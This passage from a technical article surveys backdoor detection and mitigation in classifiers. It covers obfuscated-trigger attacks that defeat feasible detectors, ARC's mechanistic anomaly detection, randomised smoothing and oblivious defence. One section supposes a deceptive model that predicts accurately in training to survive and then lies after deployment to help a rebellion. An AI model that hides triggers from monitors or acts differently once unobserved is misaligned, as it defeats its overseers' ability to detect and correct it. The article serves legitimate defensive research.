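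Snoogle also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function, which means that the owner of the secret key K can make a "punctured" key that gives the right answer on every file except x\*. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the answer on x\* still looks like a coin toss.

A binary tree is one way to build such a function. K is at the top, and at each branching point a pseudorandom generator stretches the string there into two strings, one for each branch. The bits of the file determine the path, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the string at the bottom gives the answer. To puncture the key at the three-bit file 010, Snoogle discards K and keeps only the strings at the points reached by 1, 00 and 011. These are enough to compute the answers for the other seven files, but not for 010. For a 100-bit file, Snoogle would keep 100 strings.

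The attack then works as follows:

1. Snoogle makes all files equally likely and picks K at random. It obfuscates a circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with K, and uses the result as f.
2. The referee draws x\* and shows it to Snoogle.
3. Snoogle builds a circuit that uses the punctured key on every file except x\*, where it gives the opposite of f's answer. It obfuscates this circuit to get f\*.

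The two functions disagree on only one of the 2<sup>n</sup> files. The proof that the bank can't detect the change uses another circuit, g, which Snoogle never delivers. It is built like f\*, except that the answer stored for x\* is the right one. The proof moves from the honest pair to the backdoored pair in steps that no feasible procedure can notice:

| Pair | Why it is indistinguishable from the pair above |
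|---|---|
| (f, x) | This is the honest pair |
| (f, x\*) | Both x and x\* are random files, drawn independently of f |
| (g, x\*) | f and g agree on every file, and obfuscation hides the difference in how they work |
| (f\*, x\*) | Only the stored answer differs, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which answer is right |

The last step holds because a detector that could tell g from f\* would break the pseudorandom function. A codebreaker with the punctured key could store a guess for the missing answer in a circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and run the detector on it to test whether the guess was right. Each step adds at most a negligible amount to the bank's advantage, so the first and last pairs are computationally indistinguishable too.

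The bank has the circuit's full description and the one file on which Snoogle changed the answer, yet it can detect the trigger only negligibly better than chance. With the signature backdoor, a bank that received a trigger could watch the signature check succeed. In this construction, obfuscation hides the stored answer, and x\* is an ordinary random file.

A bank with unlimited time could avoid this problem by trying every key until one matched the delivered circuit's answers on a few hundred ordinary files, then comparing that key's answer on the submitted file with the circuit's. If files are 100 bits long and a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the voting theorem guarantees that this bank loses fewer than one round in 10<sup>22</sup>.

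### How secure the assumptions are

The theorem needs some assumption of this kind. If P = NP, the bank could quickly find a circuit that fits its sample, because it can quickly check whether a given circuit fits. Polynomial-size circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and so efficiently defendable.

AI systems have recently settled several related questions. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, takes at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps to solve with n true-or-false variables, for some fixed c > 0. The new algorithm beats that bound but still takes far more than polynomial time, so it doesn't rule out one-way functions. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved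 VP ≠ VNP. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers have long regarded as an easier problem to try first. The proof is consistent with the existence of one-way functions but doesn't establish it.

The assumption about obfuscation is stronger. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction by Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai that relies on well-studied hardness assumptions, but it is efficient only in the theoretical sense. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, says that the mainstream methods would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer method called diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and it depends on less tested assumptions. ARC suggests that Snoogle might not need a general obfuscator if it had a "private" puncturable function, whose punctured key hides which input is missing.

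So nobody could carry out this attack today. The theorem matters because, if the assumptions hold, it rules out a polynomial-time detector that works for every circuit.

### When runtime detection is easier

Runtime detection can be much easier than whole-model detection if the bank has unlimited computing power or if the class of classifiers is efficiently learnable, as it is in the example where each classifier approves exactly one file.

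Runtime detection and whole-model detection are both infeasible in the worst case over all polynomial-size circuits. The theorem about runtime detection also covers whole-model detection in the same game, because an inspector without the file can't do better than a bank that has it. Goldwasser and colleagues had already proved that whole-model detection is infeasible for certain simple networks.

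ARC thinks an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function is rather unlikely to arise from ordinary training. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense, since people still understand little of how most networks work. But the proof doesn't cover this informal sense, so an automated detector may still work on a network that people can't understand.

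### Using records of how the model was made

If the bank had the original key K, it could easily catch Snoogle by computing the pseudorandom function's answer on the submitted file and rejecting the pair if the delivered circuit gave a different one. Christiano and colleagues see this as a possible way around their negative result. A developer worried about deceptive alignment can watch the model being trained, which might reveal a trigger even if the finished model is obfuscated. The researchers would like to see work on versions of the game in which the defender learns how the function was constructed.

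The example with the key may make this look easier than it is. Anyone who has K can compute f on every file, so giving the bank the key amounts to giving it the original function. More generally, if an attacker starts with f and alters it, a complete record of the attack will include f. In deceptive alignment, f is a fully cooperative model that nobody has built, so the training records needn't contain it. They would have to provide other useful information, such as when the hidden behaviour appeared or which data encouraged it.

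For some attacks, the training data would contain the information a defender needs. Kaneko studies attackers who can convey the rule for recognising triggers only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule by training on these examples, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples could learn it the same way. Kaneko concludes that the obfuscation barrier doesn't arise for such attacks, because the attacker can't choose the function directly.

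Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under one rule, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. Under the other, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models followed the single-position rule on new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. For the weighted rule, both sides did no better than chance. The attackers' models had largely memorised the training examples rather than learning a general rule.

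These defenders already had a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which a bank facing its first triggered file does not have. A developer who kept the poisoned training data would have examples but would still need to work out which were poisoned.

### Shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. In these circuits, depth grows in proportion to log n, so doubling the length of the files adds only a fixed number of layers. These circuits compute exactly the same functions as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

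The bank can't rely on learning for shallow circuits, because Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that they are not efficiently PAC learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute. Computing a discrete cube root means recovering a number from the remainder left when its cube is divided by the product of two large secret primes. The attack on general circuits also doesn't settle whether detection is feasible for shallow ones, because its proof doesn't guarantee that the obfuscated circuits are shallow.

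If the answer is yes, shallow circuits would be the first natural class known to be efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable, under that assumption about cube roots. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge. If the answer is no, an attacker could hide a trigger from every feasible detector even in a shallow circuit. Nobody appears to have published an answer as of early December 2026.

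## Detecting a trigger from how the answer was computed

To judge one file by voting, the bank has to run the classifier on many thousands of others. Christiano and colleagues also consider mechanistic defences, which run the classifier only on the submitted file and examine how it reached its answer. For example, a bank could watch for a hidden signature check to succeed, but most backdoors need not contain anything so easy to recognise. Decision trees are the only natural class for which Christiano and colleagues prove that a mechanistic defence works.

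### Counting the bits a decision tree checks

A decision tree classifies a file by checking its bits one at a time. The value of each bit determines which bit the tree checks next, until the file reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks on the way there. The theorem assumes that all files are equally likely. A random file then has an even chance of going either way at each new bit, so it reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2<sup>-k</sup>.

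Let s be the largest number of leaves a tree in the class may have, and δ the share of rounds the bank is willing to lose. The bank rejects the pair if the file reaches a leaf so deep that

2<sup>-k</sup> ≤ δ/s

and the guarantee holds whenever ε < δ<sup>2</sup>/s<sup>2</sup>. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves and a δ of 1%, δ/s is 10<sup>-5</sup>. Since 2<sup>-16</sup> is about 1.5 × 10<sup>-5</sup> and 2<sup>-17</sup> is about 0.8 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, the bank rejects any file that reaches depth 17 or more. The limit on ε is 10<sup>-10</sup>.

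Few honest files get that deep, whichever tree Snoogle chose as f. A random file reaches a given leaf at depth 17 or more with probability at most 2<sup>-17</sup>. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the file reaches one of them with probability below 0.8%.

Now suppose the pair is backdoored, and the trigger x\* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and at depth b in f\*. The two trees check at most a + b bits along these paths, so at least 2<sup>-(a+b)</sup> of all files match x\* on every bit checked. Every matching file follows the same two paths as x\*, so f and f\* disagree on all of them. For f\* to be valid, these files must make up less than one in 10<sup>10</sup> of the total, so a + b is at least 34. But Snoogle chose f before the referee drew x\*, so more than 99.2% of the time, a is at most 16. In that case b is at least 18, and the bank rejects the pair.

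To confine a change to a tiny share of files, Snoogle effectively has to make the tree check many bits, and the bank can count those bits. The bank wins at least 99.2% of rounds and uses barely more computation than the tree itself.

The bank could also defend decision trees by learning them. An algorithm that can choose its own inputs can learn a decision tree in polynomial time, and the bank can supply the answers by running the delivered tree. Learning takes many runs, whereas counting the bits takes one, but counting requires a stricter limit on ε. If files are 100 bits long, fewer than 10,000 bits are enough to describe any tree with 1,000 leaves, so the voting theorem guarantees 99% confidence for an ε of up to about 7 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, roughly 700 times what the depth rule allows.

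The assumption that all files are equally likely is a serious restriction, because real loan files are full of correlations. Suppose twenty of the bits always had the same value. A leaf reached after checking all twenty would be at depth 20, yet half of all customers might reach it, and the bank would turn them all away. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar detectors exist for other functions that, like decision trees, divide the inputs into regions and give one answer in each. They think detection may also be possible for other distributions, but they haven't proved it.

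### A backdoor made of ordinary steps

Decision trees are unusually easy to monitor because each file takes a single path, and the length of that path shows how rare it is. A Boolean formula, which combines bits with AND (∧) and OR (∨) gates, uses every gate to compute every answer. The bank might try to adapt its rule by rejecting a file if any gate receives a pair of bits that it rarely gets from random files. Thomas Read, who helped Christiano and colleagues with their proofs, found a backdoor that defeats this approach.

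For four-bit files, the original formula approves a file if its last two bits are both 1:

- f = x<sub>3</sub> ∧ x<sub>4</sub>
- f\* = (((x<sub>1</sub> ∨ (x<sub>4</sub> ∧ x<sub>2</sub>)) ∧ x<sub>2</sub>) ∨ (x<sub>4</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub>)) ∧ x<sub>3</sub>

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, shows that f\* always gives the same answer as

(x<sub>1</sub> ∧ x<sub>2</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub>) ∨ (x<sub>3</sub> ∧ x<sub>4</sub>)

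The two formulas therefore disagree only on the file 1110, which f denies and f\* approves. The table shows how the six gates of f\* process that file.

| Gate | Bits it receives from 1110 | Output | Share of all files that give it the same bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = x<sub>4</sub> ∧ x<sub>2</sub> | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B = x<sub>1</sub> ∨ A | 1 and 0 | 1 | 3/8 |
| C = B ∧ x<sub>2</sub> | 1 and 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
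| D = x<sub>4</sub> ∧ x<sub>3</sub> | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| E = C ∨ D | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| f\* = E ∧ x<sub>3</sub> | 1 and 1 | 1 | 5/16 |

The trigger is one file in 16, but every gate receives the same input from the trigger as it does from at least a quarter of all files. In the 100-bit version, the trigger is one file in 2<sup>100</sup>, and every gate still receives each of the four possible pairs from at least an eighth of all files. By negating some of the other variables, Snoogle can also put the same backdoor at any file whose last two bits are 1 and 0.

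The backdoor becomes obvious once the bank multiplies out the formula. The 100-bit version then has a part that is true only if the first 99 bits are all 1, which happens for two files in 2<sup>100</sup>. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a defence for formulas might begin by rewriting them. Choosing how to rewrite them is difficult, because multiplying out everything can make a formula exponentially longer. Fifty brackets of the form (a ∨ b) joined by ANDs, for example, expand into 2<sup>50</sup> terms. A fast method that worked for all polynomial-size formulas would also answer the open question about shallow circuits, because those circuits compute the same functions.

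### The diamond and the camera

For a neural network, nobody knows what to measure in place of depth, or how to rewrite the network so that a backdoor stands out. Christiano and colleagues would still like a mechanistic defence for networks, because they have doubts about relearning as a defence against deceptive alignment. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, training another model on its answers might produce a second one. A detector that identified the steps by which a model infers that it is no longer in training would not have this problem.

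Paul Christiano had already proposed a general approach in 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. In the standard example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond either because it will still be there or because someone will tamper with the cameras.

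Mechanistic anomaly detection would work as follows:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce that prediction in those cases.
3. When the model predicts in a new case that the diamond will appear, test whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.
4. Flag the case if it doesn't.

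The explanation has to describe how the model computed its prediction. "The model predicts a diamond because we trained it to be accurate" is true but useless here, because it would equally explain a prediction based on tampering. Suppose the model simulates physics, and the explanation is that light reaches the cameras from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the predicted pictures don't change, but the explanation no longer holds because the diamond's atoms have moved. It also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a recording, since the light no longer comes from the diamond.

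Backdoors are a simple way to test methods that detect a trigger from how the answer was computed, because a backdoored model produces the same kind of output by two clearly different mechanisms. In 2022, ARC expected that recognising a triggered input would be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor without having a triggered input to examine.

### How this differs from other kinds of monitoring

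Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas a mechanistic detector looks for unusual handling of an input. A millionaire's loan application might be unlike any other the bank has seen, yet the classifier may handle it in the usual way. Conversely, the trigger in the backdoor game is an ordinary file, so the detector looks for something unusual in how the model handles it.

The bank could instead look for unusual activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes a file. Eric Neyman, in *Heuristic Arguments*, a short talk about ARC's work, gives two reasons why this may not be enough. A simple outlier test treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It also works best when the anomaly is a linear function of the activations, which it may not be. Neyman would first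 look for features, such as the product of three activations, that explain why the model does well on trusted data, and then test whether those features also predict its performance on the new input. Such combinations matter in Read's formula, because each bit and each gate looks normal on the trigger and only the product of 99 bits is unusual.

Most interpretability research tries to describe a network's workings in terms that people can understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) instead allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it. Researchers then don't have to find a human concept for every part of the network, but they also can't check an explanation by reading it.

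Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. This includes monitoring a model's activations for misbehaviour that doesn't show up in its written reasoning.

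### Rare reasons and new reasons

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting a diamond, and a few of the trusted cases may involve tampering that nobody noticed. ARC proposed a cautious rule for an owner who is confident that bad reasons account for at most one in a million trusted cases, but cannot tell which reasons are bad. The detector flags a new case if the reasons behind it together account for no more than one in a million trusted cases, because those reasons could all be bad.

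The depth rule for decision trees works in almost the same way, but it flags files that reach a rare leaf instead of answers produced for a rare reason. It causes few false alarms because a tree with 1,000 leaves can't send many files to rare ones. A network may have far more than 1,000 reasons for its answers. ARC gives the example of a model with a billion equally common reasons for predicting a diamond. If the limit is one in a billion, every one of those reasons counts as rare, so the detector would flag every honest case. ARC considers this manageable because better trusted data would allow a lower limit.

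New situations cause a worse kind of false alarm. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, but in a new case the model predicts that a clever defence will stop a robber. The diamond will be safe, but for a new reason, so the detector may flag this case as strongly as it would flag tampering.

ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree in the trusted cases because both depend on whether the diamond is there. A clever defence still affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a robber who tampers with them has to deceive each one separately. The detector would therefore look for an explanation of why the sensors agree, instead of explaining each reading separately. As of 2022, ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of what explanations are.

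False alarms of this sort may matter less for deceptive alignment, because a developer can examine flagged cases more closely. Another difficulty is that a deceptive model might be said to act for the same reason all along, since it always does whatever serves its own goal. ARC considers a model that predicts videos but secretly wants more paperclips in the world. It predicts accurately during training in order to survive, then gives false answers after deployment to help a rebellion. ARC hopes to detect the change from what makes the answers vary. In training, they vary with what the model believes about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays fixed. After deployment, they vary with its strategy. A detector can use this difference only if the explanation is detailed enough to include it. An explanation as general as "it does what serves its goal" would cover both periods, just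 as "we trained it to be accurate" covered both kinds of diamond picture.

### What counts as an explanation, and how to find one

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the programme into defining what an explanation is, finding one for the behaviour of interest, and checking whether it covers a particular case. It identifies finding explanations as the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

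David Matolcsi worked on these problems at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical that the full plan would succeed. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he writes that ARC wanted to express explanations in a formal language for heuristic arguments, which are convincing without being proofs. For example, mathematicians are generally persuaded that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13, because this would be true if primes were scattered at random with their known density. ARC conjectures that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation of this sort that isn't much longer than the fact itself. Since a trained network is a mathematical object, ARC hopes to find explanations of its behaviour while it trains, using about as much compute as the training does. But mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without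 creating a formal language for them.

Matolcsi's greatest worry concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of a pattern in its training data, and the causes of that pattern lie in American politics. An explanation of the network has to take such patterns as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will never reveal that the good behaviour is a pretence. It is unclear which patterns an explanation should be allowed to take as given.

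The search also needs to concentrate on what the model itself uses, and Matolcsi doubts that anyone knows how to specify this. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could then use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything to do with deception.

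Explanations that refer to goals are also risky, although we rely on them in everyday life. For example, we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. Similarly, we could explain why the vault's cameras show a diamond by saying that a competent AI has the goal of making them show one. But that explanation applies whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras.

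A researcher who had returned to ARC answered these objections in 2026, in a comment on Matolcsi's post. ARC no longer accepts any purely computational fact as a given. For instance, someone with only the rules of chess and a chess program should be able to work out how much losing its queen lowers the program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing a few games. Only facts about data from the outside world may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that will do, such as the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack". The fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should break it down further.

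The reply also gives a different answer about effort. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network, with roughly as many parameters as the network, that an algorithm could use to answer typical questions about it. When a question depended on unimportant details, the algorithm would use more computation to work them out. The designers would then not have to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation, but they would still have to decide which facts about the data to model.

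These answers make the plan clearer but more demanding, as the reply acknowledges. ARC can no longer excuse a failure by calling the behaviour a brute fact. Matolcsi welcomed the update but felt too far removed from the work by then to assess it.

### Estimating what a network does without running it

ARC also changed how it measures progress in 2025. It now tries to estimate a network's average output more accurately than someone could by running the network on random inputs for the same length of time. In ARC's example of how an explanation could help, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10<sup>-18</sup>, so random testing would need about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to measure it. Someone who knew the structure could measure the three conditions separately in about three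 million runs.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and doesn't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network that reads n-bit files gives an estimated average output of 0, and the network then outputs 1 on all of the hundred files someone tries. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because nothing in the analysis connects those hundred files with the rest. If the network does output 1 on every file, there should be a structural reason, and the estimate should change only when someone finds that reason. A defender looking for a backdoor should likewise not assume that a model behaves on untested inputs as it does on tested ones.

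*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported ARC's first substantial result for neural networks in May 2026. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic type of network in which every unit in a layer feeds into every unit in the next. The method starts with a mathematical description of the distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any input. For networks of a fixed depth whose layers are n units wide, it can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time, provided n is large enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling. In practice it often took longer, because ARC had made no serious attempt to optimise the code.

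These networks were untrained, with random weights, so they contained no backdoor or deception to find. The method relies on this randomness because it starts from bell-curve approximations and tracks only the simplest departures from them. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC thinks the method would then need "advice" about which of them to track, updated at every training step. ARC expects this to be much harder than handling random networks. It has since launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for the random case.

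*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, also conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating what a network does if it is given a record of how training produced the weights. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, explained in June 2026 that the record is meant to get around obfuscation, much as Christiano and colleagues had suggested for the backdoor game. ARC plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

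Mechanistic anomaly detection has made little progress. Winer lists it as an optional part of ARC's plan and says work on it is mostly on hold. Nobody has yet stated it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer couldn't say how it would work. ARC's main plan is now to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is low enough.

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

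## Correcting the output without deciding whether the input is a trigger

The detectors described so far all decide whether a file is a trigger. A bank that only wants to make the right loan decision doesn't need to know this. It could put every file through a procedure that gives a trustworthy answer whether or not the file is a trigger, and never find out whether the classifier had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach, called mitigation, to hand-washing, an analogy from the computer scientist Or Zamir. Washing your hands removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

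Mitigation never flags an input as a trigger, so it raises no false alarms and no honest applicant has to wait for a human loan officer. But the bank also gets no warning that would give it a reason to stop buying from Snoogle.

The voting strategy already contains a mitigator, because it predicts what f would have output and the bank could use that prediction. But a bank that relearns the classifier has little need for the one it bought, so a useful mitigator has to use far fewer resources than training a new model.

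### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the bank makes many copies of the file, adds random noise to every number in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and gives the most common answer. The noise usually comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much protection this gives. If the classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, the smoothed classifier gives that same answer on every file within a distance of

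R = σ · Φ<sup>-1</sup>(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is at most t, and Φ<sup>-1</sup> is its inverse. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ<sup>-1</sup>(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. Someone could change one number in the file by just under 0.64, or a hundred numbers by just under 0.064 each, without changing the answer.

The noisy copies form a round cloud that is centred on the file and moves with it. The answer changes only once at least half the cloud lies where the classifier gives the other answer. This takes the least movement when a flat boundary separates the two answers. If 90% of the cloud is on one side of a flat boundary, the file has to move 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, to reach it. The argument holds no matter who built the classifier. If p is 0.9 on a cleaned file and cleaning moved the file by less than 0.64, the customer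 gets the answer the original file would have got.

The bank has to choose σ carefully. With no noise, the smoothed classifier is the same as Snoogle's, and with a huge amount of noise it gives every file the same answer. More noise increases R for a given p, but it also tends to push p towards ½, where R is zero.

Cohen and colleagues used smoothing to build a classifier for ImageNet photographs. On 49% of test images, it gave the right label and provably kept it under any change smaller than 0.5, which is the size of the change made by shifting one colour value in one pixel by half its range. At the time, no other method had produced such guarantees for ImageNet.

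Smoothing defends against backdoors only if the bank knows a limit on how far a triggered file can be from the original. Snoogle can design a trigger to survive any noise it anticipates, as it can when the bank compares a file with altered copies. Goldwasser et al. (2022) warn that the noise needed to disable the backdoor may make the classifier useless on files without a trigger.

Snoogle can also target one particular file and make the classifier wrong on every file around it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that this barely affects overall accuracy, because such files are so rare. All the noisy copies of the target file then get the wrong answer, and the formula may still give a large R because it guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right.

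### Correcting a polynomial

The bank could avoid this trap by running the classifier on files that are far from the suspicious one and that Snoogle can't predict. This works if a known rule connects the right answers on different files. Theorists used this technique, called random self-reduction, in the 1980s to correct faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds hours on a clock but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of its inputs. To add x and y, you can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the results. The program runs three times, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If you repeat this with many values of u, the most common result is almost certainly right.

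Vafa and colleagues explain how to do the same for polynomials. Suppose the right answer for each file is a polynomial h of the n numbers in it, with degree at most d. To keep the example simple, all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, so numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Snoogle's model f\* is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of all files. To find the right answer for a file x, the bank does the following:

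1. Pick a random row of n numbers, b.
2. Run f\* on the d + 1 files x + b, x + 2b, and so on up to x + (d + 1)b.
3. Find the polynomial in one variable, of degree at most d, that passes through these answers, and calculate its value at step 0.

All these files lie on a line through x. Along that line, h is a polynomial in one variable, so d + 1 correct values determine it. Its value at step 0 is h(x). For d = 2, the bank multiplies the first answer by 3, subtracts 3 times the second and adds the third. If the answers are 12, 20 and 31, the corrected answer is 36 − 60 + 31 = 7.

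Taken on its own, each file on the line is completely random, whichever x the customer submitted, so the chance that f\* is wrong on it is at most 1/(3(d + 1)). The chance that f\* is wrong on at least one of the d + 1 files is therefore at most 1/3, and the corrected answer is right with probability at least 2/3. If the bank repeats the procedure on 101 random lines and takes the most common result, the chance of a mistake falls below 0.1%.

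Even if Snoogle knows the method and chooses x, it can't predict b, so it could defeat the method only by making f\* wrong more often. The bank would notice that when it tested f\* on files with known answers. The bank never runs f\* on x itself, so it doesn't learn whether x was a trigger.

The procedure also takes much less computation than learning h from scratch. With n = 100 and d = 2, h has 5,151 coefficients to learn, but each line needs only three runs of f\*.

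### The functions for which this works

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their approach "oblivious defense" and prove that it works for three kinds of function. Two of these are functions of real numbers, one close to linear and the other close to a polynomial. Real numbers don't wrap around, so a line through an input x may soon leave the range of realistic inputs.

Choosing points evenly along the part of the line inside that range doesn't work either. Suppose the files fill a ball in 100 dimensions and x is at its centre. Half of the evenly chosen points would be within half a radius of the centre, but only about one file in 10<sup>30</sup> is that close. Snoogle could make f\* wrong on all of those files without visibly reducing its accuracy. The bank therefore has to choose most of its points near the edge, with probabilities that make each one a random file from the ball.

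Working back from distant points magnifies small errors. For a linear function of n numbers, the guarantee allows the error to grow by a factor of 20n. If a model sets credit limits from 100 numbers and is accurate to within $1 on nearly all files, the corrected limit is guaranteed only to within $2,000, and Snoogle can control where in that range the limit falls. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is around (nd<sup>2</sup>)<sup>d</sup>, which grows very quickly with the degree.

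A refined method for linear functions reduces the growth to about n<sup>9/10</sup>. It also prevents Snoogle from pushing a chosen customer's corrected answer up or down on average. It needs some examples with trusted answers and assumes that any noise in those answers is random, not malicious.

The third kind consists of functions of bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether a set of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The method covers functions that are close to a sum in which every non-zero weight is fairly large. Since f\* is nearly always right, the parities with fairly large weights in the correct function also have noticeable weight in f\*. The bank finds these parities by running f\* on inputs of its choice, then estimates their weights from its own trusted examples. This produces a complete new model that barely depends on which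 accurate model Snoogle delivered.

For files of n bits, this covers decision trees of depth up to log n, or about 10 for a file of 1,000 bits. The bank can build the new model in polynomial time if f\* is wrong on at most about one file in n<sup>2</sup>. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. An untrusted model can therefore save the bank a lot of computation, even though the bank never relies on any single answer from it.

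These guarantees concern a different situation from the backdoor game:

| | Backdoor game | Oblivious defence |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the correct function and the distribution of files | Snoogle | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspicious file | The referee, at random | Snoogle |
| The bank's access to the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Examples with trusted answers | None | Available, though some methods don't need them |
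| What the bank must produce | A verdict that is right when f and f\* differ | An answer that Snoogle can barely influence |

The last row makes the oblivious defence's task easier in one respect, because it allows the bank's answer on an unusual file to be wrong if an honest model might make the same kind of mistake.

The methods also assume that the bank knows how ordinary files are distributed. In the proofs, all files in some range are equally likely, which is unrealistic for loan applications. The depth rule for decision trees relied on the same unrealistic assumption.

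Nobody knows of a suitable structure in natural language. Vafa and colleagues list as an open question whether language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. To use the method on a language model, a defender would have to turn any prompt into several others that each look like a random ordinary prompt, then work out the answer to the original from the answers to those.

### When correcting is as hard as detecting

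A bank that has a corrected answer can also judge whether the input is a trigger by comparing that answer with the classifier's. ARC counts the averaging defence in the 2022 backdoor paper as a form of runtime detection.

In the backdoor game with two possible answers, recognising triggers and recovering f's answers are equally hard, because a bank that can recognise triggers can recover f's answers by flipping the delivered function's answers on those inputs. The theorem that no feasible detector works for all polynomial-size circuits therefore also implies, under the same assumptions, that no feasible method recovers f's answers for all of them.

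Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare the two tasks when the trainer is honest. The defender trains a model f, and an attacker studies it and submits an input that it hopes f will get wrong. The defender can then respond in one of two ways:

- In defence by detection, the defender either flags the input or lets f's answer stand. The probability that f is wrong and the defender doesn't flag the input must be at most δ.
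- In defence by mitigation, the defender gives a new answer and may also flag the input. The probability that the new answer is wrong and the defender doesn't flag the input must be at most δ.

In both cases, f must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and the defender may flag them with probability at most δ. The full definitions let the attacker submit a batch of inputs, and they ignore negligible probabilities.

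Any detector is also a mitigator in this sense, because the defender can return f's answer together with the detector's flag. For classification, any mitigator can also be used as a detector. The defender computes the mitigator's answer and flags the input if it differs from f's. Each input has only one right answer, so if the mitigator is right and f is wrong, they must differ. On ordinary inputs both are nearly always right, so they rarely differ and there are few false alarms. The conversion is efficient and increases the error rates only by constant factors. Gluch and Goldwasser say it is unclear whether the equivalence holds for dishonest trainers.

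### A task where only correction works

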